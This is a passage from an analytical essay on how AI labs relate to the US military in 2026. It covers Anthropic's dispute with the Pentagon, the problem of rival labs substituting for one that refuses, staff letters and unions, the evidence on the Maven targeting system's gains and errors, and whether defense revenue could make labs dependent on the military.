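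Others accept much of the Pentagon's premise but reject its conclusion. Abiri (2026), in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, credits Anthropic with resisting more forcefully than any other major AI company, but objects that the use of AI to pick bombing targets should not depend on "the moral fortitude of a single CEO". Abiri wants legislatures, treaties and the public to decide. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark, the institute's chair, praised the red lines and asked lawmakers to write them into law. Amodei also wants Congress to set the limits, according to an interview published by The Singju Post (2026).

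Almost everyone in the dispute says that elected lawmakers should decide. They disagree about what a supplier may do until lawmakers do. Michael treats whatever Congress has left legal as permitted, while Amodei treats the gap in the law as an oversight that a company need not exploit. Michael's view is stronger on surveillance, where he can point to statutes, than on autonomous weapons, where the rules he cited were written by the Pentagon, which can change them.

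Hardly anyone disputes that a company may refuse government work outright. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, filed a court brief for the government, but its senior fellow Joel Thayer accepted that a company may "criticize the government and decline its business". He argued that it may not embed itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations" (Thayer, 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*). AFPI had earlier argued that uncertainty over a supplier's conditions is itself a security risk (O’Neill, 2026, *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*).

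If accepting military work means giving up the right to object later, a lab is freer before it signs a contract than afterwards. A lab with any doubts has to settle them before it knows what the military will ask for. That gives cautious labs a reason to stay out, which is presumably not what the Pentagon wants.

### The substitution dilemma

If rivals can easily replace a lab, it can refuse military work fairly safely because the state does not need it, but its refusal prevents little. Refusal by a lab that rivals cannot replace does deprive the military of something, which gives officials a strong reason to pressure the lab.

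A lab that is easy to replace may prevent little by declining military work. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Google declined to renew its work on drone footage for Project Maven in 2018, after its staff protested, and that Amazon and Microsoft took the work over. Anthropic was harder to replace in February 2026, when Claude was the only large language model running on the Pentagon's classified networks. *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (Axios, 2026) reports that a senior official complained that removing Claude would be painful and promised to make Anthropic "pay a price for forcing our hand".

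Amodei said that the Pentagon's two main threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential. But an official who does not know how long switching suppliers will take has some use for both. Excluding a supplier is a credible threat if the military can manage without it, and compelling a supplier is worth the trouble only if the military can't.

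How replaceable a lab is also changes over time. By September, the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work to other models. A refusal therefore prevents, at most, what the military would have done with the model before a substitute was ready. Anthropic's refusal prevented only the uses it had refused to permit, because the military kept using Claude during the changeover, including in the war with Iran, and Anthropic had promised not to disrupt operations.

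The dilemma assumes that a substitute will work on the same terms, which was not quite true in 2026. OpenAI faced customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation over its deal. On March 2 it announced new contract language against deliberately tracking Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. Anthropic's talks had reportedly failed over a similar issue, so its refusal plausibly helped improve the terms its replacement obtained. But Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Nolan that Google's later deal lacked even that contractual guarantee.

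People also refuse work for reasons other than preventing it from being done. Liguori did not want to take part in killing, and Amodei said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. Those reasons still hold if a rival is willing to do the work, though refusing then achieves less.

### Refusing together

If the problem is that the Pentagon can replace any lab that refuses, the obvious answer is for every lab to refuse at once. The Pentagon was already pressing four leading labs to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In late February, Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their leaders to stand together against the use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight. Engadget's *Google and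 OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported over 450 signatures early on, almost 400 of them from Google. The total later approached a thousand, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*.

The signatories accused the government of trying to divide the companies "with fear that the other will give in". Game theorists call this an assurance problem, in which each lab would hold out if it were sure the others would too. A credible promise is enough to solve it. But if even one capable lab prefers to sell no matter what the others do, promises among the rest won't solve the problem. xAI had already agreed to classified work that week.

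OpenAI's behaviour fits an assurance problem better. Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this on February 27. OpenAI signed with the Pentagon the same day. According to thezvi, OpenAI felt it couldn't compare terms with Anthropic because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and by signing it inadvertently undercut Anthropic's position. OpenAI tried to coordinate through the Pentagon instead, asking it to offer every lab the same terms. OpenAI could also say it had met the letter's demand, since its red lines cover both uses the signatories named. The letter opposed only those two uses of AI, not military contracts in general, which made it easier for a company to agree with it and still sign a contract.

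Google signed within days of its employees' April letter and told staff it "proudly" worked with the military. By then it could point to other companies that had accepted similar terms. Former and current employees told Nolan they had less influence than in 2018. Layoffs had weakened their bargaining position, and after the Maven protests Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists that employees relied on to organise.

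The substitution dilemma also applies to employees. One DeepMind employee told the BBC that people early in their careers could replace those who leave, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). But organisers told Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, that experienced researchers are scarce and management worries about losing them. A union could turn scattered resignations into a threat to stop work together. On November 12, the two unions asked a British government body to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). DeepMind's lawyers reportedly say a union could bargain over matters such as holiday pay and hours, but not over which contracts the company takes.

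If the leading labs had all held out, no rival could have stepped in, but the group would have been as hard to replace as Anthropic was in February, and just as attractive a target for pressure. Holding out together would still have helped them, because a government cannot credibly threaten to expel every good supplier at once. It would have had to compromise, settle for weaker models or use legal compulsion.

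Rivals can also support a lab's refusal without joining it. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed their own court brief backing Anthropic's lawsuit, and OpenAI told the government that it opposed the supply chain risk designation. Rivals can give this kind of support without giving up a contract or agreeing on terms of sale. It is meant to make refusal less damaging for the lab that refuses, although it did not prevent Anthropic's exclusion.

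## What militaries have gained from faster analysis and decisions

The argument that states will draw every leading lab into defense work depends on militaries gaining a great deal from the labs' models. By autumn 2026 the American military had reportedly used language models in two operations and had given its whole workforce access to chatbots. But most of the published evidence measures how much people use these tools, with very little on what they gain from them.

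### How a language model fits into Maven

Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting software, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017, when its drones were recording more video than its analysts could watch. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed the system from 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models draw yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite pictures and drone video. A person checks the label, selects the target and compares the aircraft or missiles within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike. The same screen carries the order and shows the result. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said staff used to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems.

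Analysts can ask Maven's language model about the battlefield in plain English. It also summarises intelligence reports, looks for patterns over time in thousands of computer-vision detections, and drafts possible courses of action. It helps with slow paperwork, such as working out which intelligence the rules allow officers to share with allies. Claude did this work until the Pentagon moved Maven to other models in 2026.

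Frontier labs therefore supply one component of a larger system, and perhaps not the one that saves the most time. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent 97% of their time getting data together and 3% analysing it. If that is roughly right, putting the data in one place saves the most time, and that doesn't take a frontier model. CSIS does cite a single anonymous official's estimate that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision.

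### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-known measure of Maven's value comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, in which soldiers find, identify, rank and fire on practice targets, starting with simulations and ending with live rounds. With Maven, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. That earlier cell had more than 2,000 staff and a reputation as the most efficient in American military history.

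The study can't establish a hundredfold saving in staff. Probasco set out to learn how the Army built the system, and the research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024 and watched one development exercise. Many of the people interviewed had helped to build the software. Because Maven was in operational use, the report leaves out the details of its performance, so a reader can't tell whether "match" refers to speed, accuracy or the number of targets. The comparison is also between a cell fighting a war and one in training, with twenty years of progress in satellites and communications between them. The interviews ended nine months before Anthropic and Palantir announced that Claude would run on classified systems, so the figure probably reflects computer vision and better-organised data much more than frontier language models.

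The study has stronger evidence on what the gain required. The corps' first test of Maven, in August 2020, went badly, and one soldier said early on that AI for artillery didn't work. Engineers then sat beside the soldiers and revised the software in 90-day cycles, with at least 21 companies taking part. Such custom work moves a supplier towards being a contractor in the strong sense. In this case, Palantir and the defense contractor ECS Federal did much of it, and a lab that supplies only the model might never have to.

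### Venezuela and Iran

Evidence from real operations is more recent and harder to interpret. CSIS cites reports that the military used Claude, through an unspecified Palantir system, in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. The reports establish that the military used the model, but not what it contributed.

Much more is public about Operation Epic Fury, the 38-day air war against Iran. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude through Maven. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS says was ten times what was possible before Maven. By the end of the war they had struck 13,000, or about 340 a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said AI tools cut work that had taken hours, and sometimes days, to seconds, and that humans would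 always make the final decision to shoot (DefenseScoop). Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports that classified use of Maven rose 89% from one month to the next. On one day, users consumed about 20 billion tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes.

Nobody has published what the campaign would have looked like without the software. The number of targets a military strikes also depends on how many aircraft and weapons it has within range and the target lists its planners drew up before the war. When Breaking Defense asked what all the activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples. The Pentagon and Palantir also declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

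A military may have good evidence that it can't release, so its buying decisions are also informative. Maven had about 20,000 users in May 2025. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that it had more than 100,000 by September 2026. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense ordered that Maven become a "program of record", which gives it its own place in the long-term budget. Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Stanley said in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. Retiring old systems is a more serious commitment than adding users because it is expensive to reverse. The Pentagon clearly believes that it gains a lot from Maven, and for predicting demand, that belief matters more than whether outsiders can verify the gains.

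### A million users and one official's four hours

The evidence from the unclassified portal GenAI.mil is weaker. The War Department reported in May 2026 that more than 1.3 million people had used it in five months. Joshua Marcuse's CNAS essay, *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security’s AI Era* (2026), put the figure at 1.7 million by August. The vast majority of military work is unclassified, routine and full of documents (Fortune, 2026), so even a modest saving per person could add up.

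The Department of War says the portal has cut many tasks "from months to days", and Marcuse writes of days or weeks of work finished in minutes. Marcuse works for Google, which supplied the portal's first model. Neither claim comes with a measured comparison. The Pentagon has not released error rates or any assessment of output quality, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. Senator Warren complained in July that the Pentagon had offered only usage figures as proof of success.

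Managers can also order people to use a tool. One official told Vincent that staff may not bring a product into the office unless they have run it through AI at least once. The official wanted to force people to learn a new skill, which is sensible, but every run adds to the usage figures whether or not it improves the product.

Another official told Vincent that, with a paid Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the portal's restrictions, under which other software couldn't call the model, the official couldn't build agents, and the model couldn't access the inbox. This is one person's estimate for unspecified work, and the claim about agents seems at odds with the Pentagon's statement that users have deployed hundreds of thousands of them. The official may have meant a more capable kind of agent.

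If the estimate is roughly right, well over a million people can have access to a model while most of its potential benefit remains unrealized. The remaining gain gives the Pentagon a reason to keep buying for years. But the official already gets the faster result from an ordinary commercial product. The government version lacks connections to other software and data, which a lab could supply without changing what it researches.

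### The bottleneck objection

Even where a model makes analysis much faster, the decision may not come much sooner. The decision cycle is the time from gathering information, through analysis and choice, to action. Take a cycle of ten hours, of which analysis takes six and everything else takes four. If a model makes analysis *k* times faster, then

total time = 4 + 6/*k* hours.

| Speed-up of analysis | Total time | Speed-up of the whole cycle |
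|---|---|---|
| None | 10 hours | 1 |
| 2-fold | 7 hours | 1.4-fold |
| 10-fold | 4.6 hours | 2.2-fold |
| 100-fold | 4.06 hours | 2.46-fold |
| Without limit | 4 hours | 2.5-fold |

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. Making analysis ten times faster saves more than five hours, but making it ten times faster again saves only about half an hour. No improvement in analysis alone can make the whole cycle more than two and a half times faster.

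The remaining four hours are spent on steps that a language model does little to shorten. Defense One (2026) describes the process from a commander's request to an order for an air strike. Intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places not to hit, a specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and two further offices turn the result into a war plan and then into orders. Maven shortens some of this process. Ordinary intelligence work has similar delays. An essay in The Cipher Brief on AI in the intelligence agencies notes that an analyst may get a set of correlations from a machine in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to coordinate, for someone to validate the sources and for approval.

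The overall gain depends on the share of the cycle that a model can speed up, which is sometimes large. The US military plans its daily air missions in a cycle that nominally takes 72 hours. *Beyond Targeting*, a later CSET report (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026), estimates that AI could accelerate steps that take up 60 of those hours. By the same arithmetic, making those steps ten times faster would cut the cycle to 18 hours. Even if they took no time at all, the other 12 hours would limit the gain to sixfold.

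No such tool exists yet, and writing the software is easier than getting it the data it needs. To assign a mission, for instance, the program needs data on whether a particular pilot is currently qualified to fire a particular missile, which may be in a spreadsheet that only the squadron can open. Speeding up one step can also create a shortage at the next. Artillery units that choose targets faster run out of ammunition sooner, so the report proposes a separate system to plan their resupply. It concludes that faster processing rarely improves operations much unless commanders also change who decides and who checks.

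The bottleneck objection is right about speed, but a military might benefit in other ways. If 20 people really can do the work of 2,000, that is useful even when the decision comes no sooner. Software can also make plans easier to change. Planners now lock the list of air targets 36 hours before the strikes because one late addition means moving aircraft and crews throughout the schedule. A program could work through those changes in minutes.

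The objection is stronger against the claim that the military needs every leading lab. Once a good model has removed most of the delay in analysis, the best model saves only a little more time. In *From Data to Victory*, published in the US military's *Joint Force Quarterly*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) argue that a military needs a model that is good enough, built on data the military understands and fitted properly into its operations, rather than the most advanced one. Emil Michael puts more weight on quality. He told Vincent that he objects to relying on one model partly because its maker may fall behind the frontier. That risk is a reason to have several suppliers, but not every leading lab.

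The calculation assumes that a better model only does the same analysis faster. But a model could be worth far more than the hours it saves if it finds something no analyst would have found, as the labs' unreleased models did when they discovered flaws in cryptography.

### Errors and overreliance

In the ten-hour example, once analysis takes 36 minutes, the other steps make up 87% of the remaining time. Any further speedup has to come mainly from those steps, which is where people check the machine's work. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list the pressure to shorten them among the risks of such systems. Another risk is automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's answer. Officers may also stop double-checking because they assume the system has already compared its sources. The system's confidence scores are little help, since image classifiers can give high scores to wrong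 answers.

Rights groups fear that human review will become a formality, and an Army goal gives a rough idea of how little time reviewers could have. Probasco reports that Army leaders hoped Maven would let units make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split that work equally, they would have 72 seconds for each decision. Critics raised the same worry at a Washington hearing in September 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

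One early case shows how such an error can happen. In October 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that a survivor, Barakat, had been on his way home from work at an olive press. He lost an arm, and the two friends with him died. The US military rejected his claim. On this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the people inside, and nobody else identified them in time.

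Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Maven in December 2017. Civilian harm rose afterward, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it. These findings don't show that Maven caused the rise, because the military keeps secret which strikes the software aided, and the number of strikes or the rules for them may also have changed. But they are evidence against the claim that better detection by itself protects civilians.

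Both cases involve computer vision. Language models can also make things up, which is why Khlaaf objects to using them in targeting. Grossman and Goldman explain that war is a hard subject for these models because good data on it is scarce. By contrast, models became good at writing code partly because the internet is full of it and a computer can easily check whether it works.

People don't always defer to the software. When the accuracy of Maven's algorithms dropped during the XVIII Airborne Corps' work, operators switched them off, and engineers improved one that had struggled with changing weather. Soldiers have time for this in an exercise, but checking is harder in war. Some errors also arise before the software runs. The strike on a school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war, for example, reportedly resulted from outdated intelligence.

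None of this has visibly reduced the Pentagon's demand for AI. If anything, errors give it a reason to ask suppliers for more testing and more models adapted to military data, which would bring the labs closer to its operations.

### What electricity did for armies and navies

The slow and uneven gains so far fit a theory that predates all of these systems. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that general-purpose technologies have broad military effects that come late. These technologies, such as electricity, spread across most of the economy, keep improving and make other inventions more useful. Some of their military effects are indirect, because they also increase what civilian industry can produce for a war. Militaries with a strong civilian industry behind them gain the most.

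Factories began to install electric dynamos in the 1870s, but the full effect on manufacturing came only in the 1920s, after owners redesigned their plants around a separate motor for each machine. Militaries were slow too. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about fifteen years to adopt it fully, partly because captains at sea didn't want orders from people on land.

Ding and Dafoe test the importance of civilian industry by comparing Britain with Russia. The Russian military tried hard to electrify, paying for research, training scientists and buying more electricity than anyone else in the country. But Russian industry depended on foreign suppliers for key parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had only twenty-five telephones. The Germans could read its marching orders, and they took 100,000 prisoners. Russia stayed far closer to Britain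 in submarines, a much narrower technology, so general backwardness can't fully explain why it lagged in electrification.

Two countries and one technology are a small sample, and software doesn't require anyone to rebuild a factory. GenAI.mil reached a million people in months. Ding and Dafoe probably wouldn't count a login as adoption, since they explicitly refuse to count the purchase of a single dynamo. The squadron spreadsheets and the official's four hours suggest that the Pentagon is still at an early stage, although AI may well get through the later stages much faster than electricity did.

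If the theory holds for AI, military demand will last, because new uses will keep appearing for decades. The theory also implies that the military depends on the civilian market. American companies and universities invested many times more in electricity than the Navy spent on all its ships, and the Navy's best electricians kept leaving for civilian jobs. A government that pulled AI labs away from their ordinary customers would risk weakening the industry that its military relies on.

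During the First World War, many leading American electrical manufacturers estimated that 90 to 95 percent of their plants were supporting government needs, and the War Industries Board restricted civilian use of electricity in important industrial centers. These companies made a general-purpose technology, but during the war they worked mainly as defense contractors.

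## Whether defense money can make labs dependent on it

The electrical manufacturers' war work was temporary. Philipp Dubach argues in *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors* that military revenue is usually much harder to give up. His main example is Lockheed, which needed a government loan guarantee in 1971 after one of its airliners nearly bankrupted it. Lockheed now gets 92.5% of its revenue from government contracts. This shift took about 50 years, and Dubach expects AI labs to make the same shift faster.

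On this account, a lab can come to depend on defense money without anyone ordering it to stay. Labs burn billions of dollars a year, so they value income that won't vanish when a rival releases a better model, and military contracts seem to offer it. About 56% of the Pentagon's contract dollars go through a type of contract that runs for five years, with options to extend. Classified work also requires separate offices and security rules, as well as staff with security clearances, which take an average of 243 days to process. A lab that has paid for these has an advantage over rivals that haven't, and a reason to seek more classified work. The military, in turn, builds its systems around the lab's model and finds it expensive to change supplier. Dubach calls the result a "one-way revenue ratchet".

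Dubach's own figures for Palantir don't fit the ratchet very well. Governments provided 53.7% of its revenue in fiscal 2025, down from 58.2% in 2021, because its commercial sales grew faster. Governments' share of Lockheed's revenue is so high partly because Lockheed stopped making airliners.

### The $13.4 billion request was mostly for drones

Dubach writes that the Pentagon's AI budget rose about sevenfold, from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2025 to a request for $13.4 billion in fiscal 2026. But the larger figure is mostly for uncrewed vehicles, so it is not really an AI budget. A senior defense official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* described it as money for "autonomy and autonomous systems", including $9.4 billion for aerial drones. Most of the rest was for land, surface and underwater vehicles. CDO Magazine (2025) lists $1.2 billion for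 software and integration and only $200 million for AI and automation technologies, about 1.5% of the total.

So the sevenfold rise probably comes from comparing an AI budget with a drone budget. Dubach also describes the $13.4 billion as a standalone line item, whereas Sherman (2025), in *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, found it spread across the budget. Many drones use AI, but drone makers mostly need image recognition and navigation software, which they can get without a frontier lab.

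### How much a lab would have to earn

Suppose a lab earns *R* from its other customers. For government to provide a share *s* of its total revenue, the lab needs government revenue of

*G* = *sR* / (1 − *s*).

OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). The table applies the shares Dubach gives for three companies to a hypothetical lab with half that revenue, $50 billion, from non-defense customers.

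| Company to match | Share of revenue | Government revenue the lab would need |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing (defense only) | 35.8% | $28 billion |
| Palantir | 53.7% | $58 billion |
| Lockheed Martin | 92.5% | $617 billion |

The last figure is about 60% of everything Congress provided for the Pentagon in fiscal 2026. The whole $13.4 billion request, including drones, was only about 13% of the two labs' combined revenue.

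Labs' actual contracts are far smaller. A $200 million ceiling was about 1.4% of Anthropic's annualised revenue of $14 billion in February 2026, and it would be 0.4% for a lab with $50 billion. Both percentages overstate dependence because they are calculated as if the Pentagon paid the full ceiling within one year. When the Pentagon signed its two 2025 deals with OpenAI, it committed about $5.5 million, or about 0.04% of the $13.1 billion that Dubach gives as the company's revenue that year.

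A chart in Dubach's essay puts OpenAI's dependence on government at 5% and Anthropic's at 2%. For OpenAI, 5% would be about $655 million, more than three times the full ceiling of its Pentagon contract. The known military contracts are too small to account for that amount, though civilian agencies might account for some of it.

Some contracts may not be publicly known. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that prototype agreements, the kind the labs signed in 2025, don't appear in USAspending, the usual public database of government contracts. Its analysis found that nine AI companies together had more than $5.8 billion earmarked for Pentagon work in the last fiscal year. It chose companies that had won recent awards from the Pentagon's AI office or owned a large stake in a winner, so the total covers much more than the labs' models. Even if OpenAI and Anthropic had received all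 of it, it would have equalled only about 6% of their combined annualised revenue.

The military's share of revenue is even smaller at Google and Meta, because they earn so much from advertising. xAI is the exception because its owner, SpaceX, has a substantial defense business that includes launching military satellites. A lab can become part of a defense contractor through a merger, even if its own military sales don't grow.

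### The 2027 request

The Pentagon's plans for fiscal 2027 look big enough to change these calculations. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book*, the Department of War requests $58.5 billion for AI and for the systems that connect commanders across the services. That is almost exactly what a lab with $50 billion of other revenue would need to match Palantir's share.

But one lab would have to receive every dollar, and most of the money is for computing infrastructure, which labs don't sell. The request sets aside $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal", which consists mainly of government-owned computing. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the Pentagon wants to build secure data centers at several sites and fill them with processors and supercomputers. It also gives a spending plan of $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027.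 The overview calls the $46 billion a multi-year investment, which may explain the difference. The obvious beneficiaries of this spending are chipmakers and construction companies.

The labs' most likely source of defense income is a $6.8 billion item for putting commercial and department-built AI into military systems. If a single lab with $50 billion of other revenue won all of it, the government would provide 12% of that lab's revenue. Adding the $2.3 billion for Maven and a related targeting network, and the $2.2 billion for AI research, would raise that share to 18%. In practice, several labs would compete for the money with Palantir, the cloud companies and traditional contractors.

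Congress may never fund the AI Arsenal. The money is part of a $350 billion package that the administration wants to pass through reconciliation, which lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. *Trump pushes $350B military bill, says Democrats will "block and resist"* (Mesa, 2026) reports that the House had adopted a framework with only $60 billion for defense, and that President Trump was urging the Senate to act before Democrats take control of Congress in January. A week later, Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026).

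The Senate Appropriations Committee rescued nearly $69 billion of the package by moving it into the regular annual budget, with missile defense and F-35 fighters among the main beneficiaries. Requests can still be far from appropriations, as with the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group. The group received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and then asked for $54.6 billion, of which only $1 billion was in the regular budget (Breaking Defense, 2026). The committee added $3 billion.

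Dubach thinks defense money is attractive because it is predictable. The AI Arsenal is a poor example of predictable funding, since 79% of the 2027 request for AI and command systems depends on a single bill that Congress may not pass. The committee criticized the wider package on similar grounds, writing that progress would not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone".

### Who pays to switch

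Dubach says that the cost of replacing a supplier becomes "close to prohibitive" once its product is embedded in classified systems. But the Pentagon bears that cost, so the military comes to depend on the lab and the lab gains bargaining power, which is nearly the opposite of the lab depending on the military.

Replacing a supplier also turned out to be easier than Dubach expected, at least for language models. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Anthropic's models in a little over six months. Engineers can replace the model in a system such as Maven while leaving the data connections, screens and procedures in place. Palantir, which supplies those, is much harder to remove. Dubach notes that Palantir's Maven contract grew from $480 million to nearly $1.3 billion.

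A lab has switching costs too, but they look affordable. Dubach gives the average pay of an American with a security clearance as $119,131. If a lab with $50 billion in revenue employed 100 such people at ten times that pay, they would cost it about $119 million a year, or 0.24% of its revenue. Secure buildings would add to this, but a lab that wanted to leave defense work could write off the whole amount. The staff would probably have little trouble finding other work, since at least half a million jobs that require a clearance are vacant.

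The long contracts also bind the military less than their length suggests. The five-year contracts Dubach describes guarantee only a minimum order, and the military decides how much more to buy. Dubach calls government revenue "politically protected", but the essay opens with President Trump ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once. An order like that would give a lab's finance director reason to rely less on government income.

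The remaining argument is mostly about people inside the lab. A defense division has managers who want it to grow and salespeople with targets to meet, and they will object when the company considers leaving defense work. At the time of Dubach's essay, OpenAI was advertising for directors of defense accounts with revenue targets above $2 million a year, a very small start for a company with $13.1 billion in revenue.

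### Losses and the next downturn

For companies that lose money, it may be better to compare defense payments with losses than with revenue. Dubach estimates that OpenAI burned about $8 billion in 2025 and that Anthropic burns $3 billion to $5 billion a year. If the Pentagon paid either company a full $200 million in one year, it would cover 2.5% of OpenAI's losses or 4% to 7% of Anthropic's. Those percentages are higher than the payment's share of revenue, but investors would still have to cover nearly all the rest.

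Phenomenal World's *Defense Dividends* (2026) argues that the military is a "vital hedge" for AI companies whose ordinary business is not profitable enough. It cites a 2025 MIT study in which 95% of organisations got no return from generative AI. The study measured customers' returns rather than the labs', and the labs' revenue has since grown enormously, although customers who see no return may eventually stop paying.

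A lab could most easily become more dependent on defense money through a downturn. A lab that earns $2 billion from the military and $50 billion from other customers gets just under 4% of its revenue from the military. If its other revenue fell by 90%, the military's share would rise to 29% without any new contracts. Fewer investors would also be willing to cover the lab's losses, and the military, as its remaining large customer, could ask a lot of it.

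Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense*, a commentary from late 2025, describes how this might happen. Defense agencies would take over some of the basic AI research that private companies could no longer afford. Contractors with less capital would have to tailor their work to particular military problems, which would make them contractors in the strong sense. But the commentary also argues that the US government probably wouldn't be willing to pay, since its support for basic science has been shrinking. A 90% fall is an extreme assumption, and the 2026 revenue figures give no sign of one. Still, the example shows that a lab's present revenue shares are weak evidence of how it would behave in a crisis.

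### Power, chips and loans

The government can also help or hurt a lab without buying anything from it. Srnicek argues that AI companies need the state for land, energy and minerals, and this need doesn't depend on how much they sell to the Pentagon. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in annual revenue needs a new data center to earn a tenth of that, and a dispute over permits or a grid connection delays the building by six months. The lab loses $2.5 billion, more than twelve times the ceiling of its Pentagon contract. Chip export rules and tariffs could matter just as much, because they affect the number of processors a lab can get, their price, and the number its foreign rivals can buy.

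Needing government permits makes labs much more dependent than any defense contract has so far, but on the state in general rather than the Pentagon. The Commerce Department runs chip export controls, and local governments and utilities have considerable influence over data centers. Permits could turn labs into defense contractors only if officials made them conditional on military work. A president could press for that, or a lab might volunteer for military work in the hope of better treatment, and neither would show up in the lab's accounts.

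The Pentagon does have some financial tools of its own. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $20 billion to support loans by the department's Office of Strategic Capital, which has authority to lend up to $200 billion. It requests another $1 billion for an investment fund whose possible targets include energy generation and AI hardware. A lab or data-center company that borrowed $10 billion from the Pentagon would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with it, even though the loan would not count as military revenue. Both requests are part of the same stalled package as the AI Arsenal.

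Dubach also expects government-funded computing to draw labs into defense work. That could happen if the Pentagon let them train commercial models in its new data centers, and the budget document mentions a "strategic training core". But the official who described the plan to DefenseScoop spoke only of use by the Pentagon and the rest of the federal government. Labs can also get computing elsewhere. The $500 billion private Stargate plan for OpenAI's computing is more than ten times the size of the proposed AI Arsenal.

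### Investors and lobbyists

A lab's investors may care about military work for reasons that have little to do with the income. Palantir had a market value of about $320 billion in February 2026, some 71 times its annual revenue. Dubach explains this by arguing that government work validates its technology while commercial customers justify its price. OpenAI was valued at $840 billion at the time. If a quarrel with the Pentagon lowered that valuation by even 1%, investors would lose $8.4 billion on paper, 42 times the contract's ceiling. A quarrel could also raise the valuation if customers admired the lab for refusing.

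Some investors have closer ties to the government. Reflection, one of the eight companies with a classified-network agreement, has money from 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner and, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports, led the deal with Reflection. Venture capital investment in defense technology nearly doubled from about $27 billion in 2024 to $49 billion in 2025. Most of those investors back companies built for military customers, so they are betting on the defense sector rather than on a frontier lab becoming a contractor. The largest asset managers spread their investments widely. Phenomenal World notes that BlackRock owns shares in both American and European arms makers. It has little need for any particular lab to join them.

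The Bulletin found that the nine AI companies' spending on defense-related lobbying rose from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, the companies and their employees also increased their contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%. People also move between the companies and the military. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, on its board, and the Army swore in Meta's Andrew Bosworth and three other technology executives to advise on innovation.

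All this shows that the companies want military business, or at least a say in military policy. It is weaker evidence that they need the business. For nine companies of this size, $7.7 million is trivial, and they could stop spending it at any time. Personal ties may last longer, since a board member with a career in intelligence will probably see military work as normal and worth doing. Such ties could influence what a lab's leaders want even if the lab doesn't depend on defense money.

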